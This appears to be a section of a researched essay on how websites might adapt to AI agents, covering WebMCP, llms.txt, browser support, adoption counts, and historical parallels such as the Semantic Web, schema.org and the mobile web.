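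The users' case is strongest when an agent does one errand in its user's own account, at an ordinary pace and with the user approving the purchase. It is weaker when the agent doesn't identify itself, because the site's owner then can't treat it differently from a fraudster or trace a fault to the company that made it. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, and Perplexity had reason to expect that Amazon would block its agent. As long as site owners can use identification to block competitors, agent companies have a reason to withhold it, even though owners need it for security.

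## Will the web be rebuilt for language models?

The web could go in four directions. Agents may get so good at using today's pages that site owners leave the pages unchanged. Sites may add a second interface for agents and keep the first for people. A few large platforms may connect privately to chosen partners. Or machine interfaces may replace pages that people use now. More than one of these could happen, since restaurant, newspaper and payroll sites have little in common.

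### Agents adapt and sites stay as they are

The number of websites is a good reason to expect agents to do most of the adapting. In *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, Le Hegaret (2026), who runs technical strategy at W3C, recalls that a year earlier the common expectation was that agents would bypass the browser and use APIs and MCP servers. Le Hegaret now thinks there will probably never be as many MCP servers as websites. Companies keep relying on their sites because the browser already handles sign-in, keeps each site's data separate and lets a person step in.

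Agent developers have to support ordinary pages anyway, because most sites offer no tools for agents, and the rest may not offer tools for every task. An agent that can do everything on a page that a person can may not need a special connector. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, finds it ironic that people expect AI to become superintelligent and also want "special AI training wheels" to help it use the web. Christian Heilmann, who writes about web development, wonders whether agent companies will treat WebMCP as optional and "keep brute forcing their way through the web".

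The team behind WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, has a more principled version of this argument. In a statement that Grigsby quotes, the team calls an agent a kind of assistive technology that "should operate a site as the user would". If agents struggle with a page, the team wants the developer to keep one interface for everyone and improve its HTML and accessibility labels, which would also help people. In a longer extract in *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team adds that tools won't be as reliable as their supporters hope, because the model still has to choose a tool based on a description in ordinary language.

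The usual reply is that agents work faster and more cheaply with tools built for them. Yoav Weiss's *Why WebMCP matters* (2026) describes a test by the checkout team at Shopify, where he works. Agents using WebMCP finished 2.7 times as fast as agents operating the browser and cost 58% less. They succeeded in all 60 attempts, compared with 56 of 60 for the browser agents, so the tools mostly saved time and money. Shopify has an interest in the result, but the academic comparisons described earlier also found savings.

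Those savings matter more to some people than to others. If an errand costs ten cents through the page and 4.2 cents with tools, a shopper wouldn't care about the difference, but a company running ten million errands a day would save $580,000 a day. The shopper might still care about waiting 22 seconds instead of a minute. Agent companies can therefore have good reason to want connectors even when their agents use computers well enough to finish tasks without them.

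### Sites add a second interface

Weiss describes three ways an agent can use a service. It can call the company's servers directly, show part of the site inside a chat, or work in the page alongside the user. He prefers the last because the developer keeps control of the site and the user can take over at any point. But the demonstrations he saw that relied on screenshots or the DOM were slow and clumsy, so he wants pages to offer tools to agents.

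Tools could also let a shop offer help that its pages don't. Weiss gives the example of a customer who wants light skis, 175 to 177 centimetres long and 80 to 85 millimetres wide under the foot. Few shops have a filter for every measurement, so the customer has to open one product after another. An agent could check the details and help plan the rest of the purchase, as an experienced salesperson would. The shop could build its own assistant, but a set of tools is simpler, and some customers would rather use an agent they already know.

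Apple's own design for Siri weakens the claim that accessible controls are all an agent needs. Dominic Farolino, the Google engineer who defended WebMCP in the W3C TAG's architecture review, wrote there that Siri's new AI features operate Mac programs only through App Intents, which are actions that developers declare in advance. Mac programs are known for good accessibility information, yet Apple still added a separate layer. The comparison isn't exact, because Apple has much more control over Mac software than anyone has over websites.

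*WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026) makes the best case against a second interface, but accepts that tools can be useful. A tool can represent a whole task, such as "book Berlin to Amsterdam in August for one adult and two infants", whereas an accessibility tree can list only the separate controls, such as an origin field, a date picker and a passenger counter. The essay also mentions Léonie Watson, a screen reader user who chairs W3C's board. She describes an assistant that lets her search for clothes, ask about them and fill a basket by voice, which is close to the only way she has been able to shop for clothes independently.

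The danger is that site owners will neglect the pages. In the draft's example, a tool adds a product to the basket by calling the shop's server directly. If the visible button doesn't work with a screen reader, the agent still succeeds, and the owner loses a sign of the problem. Separate "accessible versions" of websites decayed in the same way once they stopped being the main version. The essay proposes tying each tool to a real, accessible control, so that developers have to keep the control working. It acknowledges that a browser could check that the control exists, but not how good it is.

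Supporters of a second web interface for agents don't expect it to replace the one built for people. Salkever (2026), in *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface*, expects agents to handle the mechanical work and bring people back for decisions and anything worth looking at. Salkever edits publications for the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, so he is not a neutral source.

### A few platforms connect privately

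A large retailer may prefer to sign contracts with a few agent companies. It can then settle in advance who pays for a mistaken order, which products the agent may show and whether the retailer earns anything from advertising. It also has fewer agents to test its tools with, and its customers get a connection that someone has agreed to maintain.

Galilee and colleagues warn of a future in which "a handful of stacks own discovery, identity, and payments". A small restaurant would then reach customers only through a company that had a deal with their assistant. Cloudflare sells the open alternative, but the worry is reasonable. Galilee and colleagues also point out that open standards for websites won't keep the web open if nearly everyone uses the same few agents.

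Agent traffic is already concentrated, but the leaders have changed quickly. In June 2026, four products accounted for about 92% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security measured, according to figures in Le Hegaret. Comet had 47.6% in June, but Meta's Muse was ahead of it by November. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, had 16.5% in June and has since been merged into ChatGPT.

Several large companies are building shared systems that let AI agents shop. Google launched its Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026 with partners including Shopify, Etsy, Walmart, Target and Wayfair, and Mastercard introduced a payment system for agents the same day (PPC Land). Google presents the protocol as an open standard, so these launches don't show that the web is closing, though a retailer can use an open standard and still accept requests only from its partners.

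### Machine interfaces replace pages

Business software is the most likely part of the web to be rebuilt for language models. Many employees open a payroll or sales system only to enter a record or look one up, and few would mind losing the web page. In April 2026 Salesforce announced Headless 360, which makes every function of its platform available through an API, an MCP tool or a command line. PPC Land describes this as ending the requirement to use a browser. The business-software tests described earlier offer some support for Salesforce's approach, since a single general API tool did about as well as a browser and cost far less.

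In *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, Nabors (2026) extends the idea to the public web, where pages might become a fallback as people move to agents. Tax forms are one example, and few people would probably object. But people often enjoy choosing a dress or a holiday, and those choices depend on pictures.

Making the browser optional is also a much smaller step than removing the pages. About one visitor in 500 is an agent, so a public site that removed its pages would lose nearly all its visitors.

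### Earlier attempts to change the web

In 2001, Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila described a "Semantic Web" in *Scientific American*. In their opening story, software agents find a nearby physiotherapist who takes the family's insurance and fit the appointments around two people's schedules. This required site owners to label their information in formal vocabularies, but they had little reason to do so because no popular program used the labels. The writer Cory Doctorow argued the same year that people would be too lazy to label things properly, and that some would lie.

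Language models remove part of this problem because they can read unlabelled pages, but that also gives site owners even less reason to add labels. Members of W3C's architecture group noticed WebMCP's resemblance to the Semantic Web while reviewing it, and one reported that developers at a conference had asked whether WebMCP duplicated the Semantic Web (W3C TAG).

schema.org had a similar aim but spread widely. Search engines used its labels to show prices, ratings or cooking times beneath a link, so owners could see the benefit in search results. In 2015 R. V. Guha, Dan Brickley and Steve Macbeth, who worked on the project, reported that 31% of pages in a sample of 10 billion had the markup, up from 22% a year earlier. The reward wasn't the only reason. Google had been showing richer results for older formats since 2009, but schema.org gave owners one vocabulary that all the main search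 engines accepted.

WebMCP doesn't yet offer a comparable reward. Nabors notes that it won't help people or agents discover a site. A search engine or assistant could change this by favouring sites with working tools, and owners would probably respond quickly.

The mobile web is a better guide to timing. Phones adapted to the web first, as the original iPhone did in 2007 by showing desktop pages and letting people zoom in. Many site owners then built separate mobile sites, often with fewer features. Responsive design, which Ethan Marcotte named in 2010, largely replaced those sites by letting one page rearrange itself to fit any screen.

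In April 2015 Google began to favour mobile-friendly pages in searches on phones. It said the share of mobile-friendly sites had risen by 4.7 percentage points in the two months since it announced the change. By late 2016, StatCounter was recording more web use on phones and tablets than on desktop computers. Site owners therefore had two strong reasons to redesign, their search ranking and a very large number of customers, and agents don't yet offer either. The form version of WebMCP resembles responsive design in one way, because people and agents use the same form and the owner has only one to maintain.

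Companies can restrict a public API or start charging for it once it succeeds. Twitter let outside developers build apps on its free API for years, then limited those apps in 2012. In 2023 it banned rival apps and moved most access to paid plans. Reddit began charging heavy users 24 cents per 1,000 requests the same year. The developer of Apollo, a popular Reddit app, estimated that the app's seven billion requests a month would cost about $20 million a year, and shut it down.

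Both companies earned money from advertising in their own apps and pages, and people could avoid the ads by using someone else's app. Reddit's chief executive also objected to giving its data to AI companies for free. A site that offers free tools to agents today could do the same once agents become important to its business. Agent developers know this, so they have another reason to keep their agents good at using ordinary pages.

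### Standards and browser support

WebMCP is a draft from a W3C Community Group, not a web standard. Companies and individuals can use these groups to develop ideas without W3C's endorsement, and the draft states that it isn't "on the W3C Standards Track" (Web Machine Learning Community Group). This was still the case when Nabors wrote in September 2026, and Chrome for Developers still called WebMCP a proposed standard in October. W3C members have discussed moving the work to a formal working group. According to the architecture group's September minutes, Le Hegaret was trying to set up a group on how pages communicate with browsers that contain agents.

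Reviewers have also worried that MCP, the protocol WebMCP is named after, wouldn't last. This was the architecture group's "loudest concern" in late 2025, according to the December minutes from W3C (2025). Anthropic then transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation so that no single AI company would control it.

Google announced a public trial of WebMCP in May 2026, starting with Chrome 149. In such a trial, called an origin trial, a site owner registers for a token that switches an experimental feature on for real visitors, who don't have to change any settings. In September, Nabors criticised Microsoft for helping to write the draft and then hiding the feature behind a flag in Edge, a setting that users had to turn on themselves. Microsoft has since started its own trial. The Web Machine Learning Community Group listed this support on 5 November:

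| Browser or product | WebMCP support |
|---|---|
| Chrome | origin trial, from version 149 |
| Edge | origin trial, from version 150 |
| ChatGPT desktop app | supported |
| Brave | experimental, in its Leo assistant |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | planned, off by default |
| Firefox | position under discussion |
| Safari | position under discussion |

The entry for Safari makes WebKit's position on WebMCP look more favorable than it has been. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* dates WebKit's formal opposition to 11 June, and Weiss was still trying to answer that opposition in October.

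Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has been more open to the idea. In June one of its reviewers proposed staying neutral until there was evidence of how sites used WebMCP. By August, Farolino said Mozilla agreed that agents needed more than better HTML and supported the scripted version of WebMCP, with some changes. In October he asked the architecture group to wait for Mozilla's updated position before publishing its own (W3C TAG). These are Google's accounts of Mozilla's view, so they may be a little optimistic.

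Safari's support for WebMCP matters because the browser is so common on phones. If Safari never adds it, site owners can still offer tools to agents in other browsers, but they will reach fewer customers. They can also load a polyfill, a script that imitates a missing browser feature, although an agent still has to know how to call the tools.

### How many sites have added anything?

Most of the available adoption counts are for llms.txt, the index file for language models. Originality.ai, which tracks more than three million sites, found the file on 4,088 of them in June 2025 and 36,120 in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* (2026). Adoption grew rapidly but reached only about 1.2% of the sites.

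Other samples give higher figures. Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) found the file or its longer companion, llms-full.txt, on 8.3% of the 10,000 most popular domains in September. Rankability couldn't tell whether another 42% had either file, so the true share may be higher. Common Crawl, which archives a large part of the web, sampled only sites that its crawler could reach and received text from 11.72% of the addresses where it looked for the file.

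For the other formats, Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* uses a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, after removing advertising servers and similar addresses. webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026) lists the results from April:

| Feature | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| robots.txt | 78% |
| robots.txt with preferences about AI use | 4% |
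| Markdown on request | 3.9% |
| MCP server cards and API catalogues combined | fewer than 15 sites |

An MCP server card is a public file that agents can use to discover a server. The last row covers only these cards, and a company can run a server without one. An agent that looked for a card on a popular site in April would almost never have found one.

The number of sites with WebMCP is much less clear. Farolino reported in August that pages in Chrome's trial had registered scripted tools more than 172 million times and form tools about 20,000 times. Minutes from a meeting three days earlier record "a couple million" form registrations, so at least one of the two form counts must be wrong (W3C TAG).

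A page registers its tools each time someone opens it. If every page had eight tools, 172 million registrations would represent 21.5 million page views, which a few large shopping platforms could produce. The registration count also doesn't show how often agents called the tools. It is evidence that WebMCP has run on busy sites, but poor evidence that it is common or useful.

Evidence of use is weak for llms.txt as well. PPC Land reports that 97% of llms.txt files received no requests from AI systems. Documentation for programmers may be an exception. Salkever reports that AI bots made 11.6% of more than ten million requests to the documentation site of Adyen, a payments company. Most of the generative AI traffic came from assistants helping developers with code, and Adyen added llms.txt and Markdown pages for these assistants. Clean text is clearly useful for coding help, but an agent booking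 a table at the bistro can probably read the menu as it is.

### Sites wait for agents, and agents wait for sites

A site owner gains nothing from adding WebMCP tools until agents call them, and an agent company gains little from supporting WebMCP until enough sites have tools. Meyer (2026) reported in *WebMCP Reality Check* that no major agent was calling these tools in May 2026.

Suppose tools make an errand 80% cheaper for an agent company, but only one in a hundred of its errands takes place on a site that has them. The company's total bill falls by 0.8%, which may not cover the cost of adding and testing support. If a fifth of its errands are on such sites, the bill falls by 16%, and supporting the tools is much easier to justify.

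A large platform can change that share without persuading each owner. Weiss describes how Shopify added WebMCP tools to its merchants' storefronts and later to checkout. Thousands of small shops can therefore have tools even if their owners have never heard of WebMCP. Shopify has more reason to do this than Amazon, because it earns money when its merchants sell more and doesn't depend on shoppers browsing a marketplace of its own.

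OpenAI added WebMCP support to the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app on 26 August. ChatGPT and Codex can now use a site's tools when they visit it (nekuda, 2026, *ChatGPT Now Supports WebMCP*). OpenAI also ran a competition for developers, with Google Chrome, Cloudflare, Shopify, Netlify, Vercel and Render as partners. Two days later, Southern (2026) reported in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products.

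Cloudflare offers WebMCP to the sites it serves and supports it in Kitesurf, its browser for agents. Its readiness score is meant to put pressure on other site owners. According to webhosting.today, Cloudflare compares the score to Lighthouse, Google's tool for grading a page's speed and security, which encouraged owners to follow web standards by making their failures visible. But an owner with few agent visitors can ignore a low readiness score more easily than a slow page, which customers notice.

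These companies have largely dealt with the first half of the problem, since a major agent can now call tools and a major shopping platform offers them. But independent sites don't have much reason to join in yet. The bistro would still have to pay a developer to serve a handful of agents. Weiss adds that developers can test their tools with a plain model but not with the complete agents customers use, which have their own instructions and security checks. An owner can therefore add tools and still not know whether ChatGPT will complete a booking.

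The companies spending money to break this deadlock also have the most to gain. Nabors describes adopting WebMCP as joining a bet with Google and OpenAI, and suggests that interested site owners try it on one important task and watch the usage for three to six months. That seems sensible, because it limits the cost and produces the evidence missing from the public counts.

### What would favour each outcome?

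The most useful evidence would come from sites where agents can choose between tools and pages. The number of tools that site owners register is weak evidence, because owners may register some only in case agents use them later.

| Outcome | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Agents adapt | Agents finish as many tasks through pages, at nearly the same speed and price. Owners stop updating their tools because few agents call them. |
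| Second interface | Agents complete a growing share of orders and bookings through tools, including on small independent sites. Firefox and Safari add support. |
| Private connections | Large sites give tools to partners and block other agents. Most purchases by agents go through a few assistants with contracts. |
| Machine interfaces replace pages | Companies launch services without pages for people, or close pages they already have, and customers stay. |

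Some evidence would be ambiguous. If agents made many more purchases on Shopify's stores, this could support either open tools or a web that depends on a few platforms, depending on whether an unknown agent could use the stores' tools on the same terms as ChatGPT. If Salesforce's customers stopped opening its pages, that would be good evidence about business software but weak evidence about how diners would use restaurant websites.

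A change in search would probably have the fastest effect. If Google or ChatGPT started recommending restaurants whose booking tools worked, owners would have the kind of incentive that helped schema.org spread, and the bistro might ask its booking company for a tool within weeks. If agents instead became so cheap that nobody noticed the cost of having one click through a form, the owner could reasonably leave the site alone.
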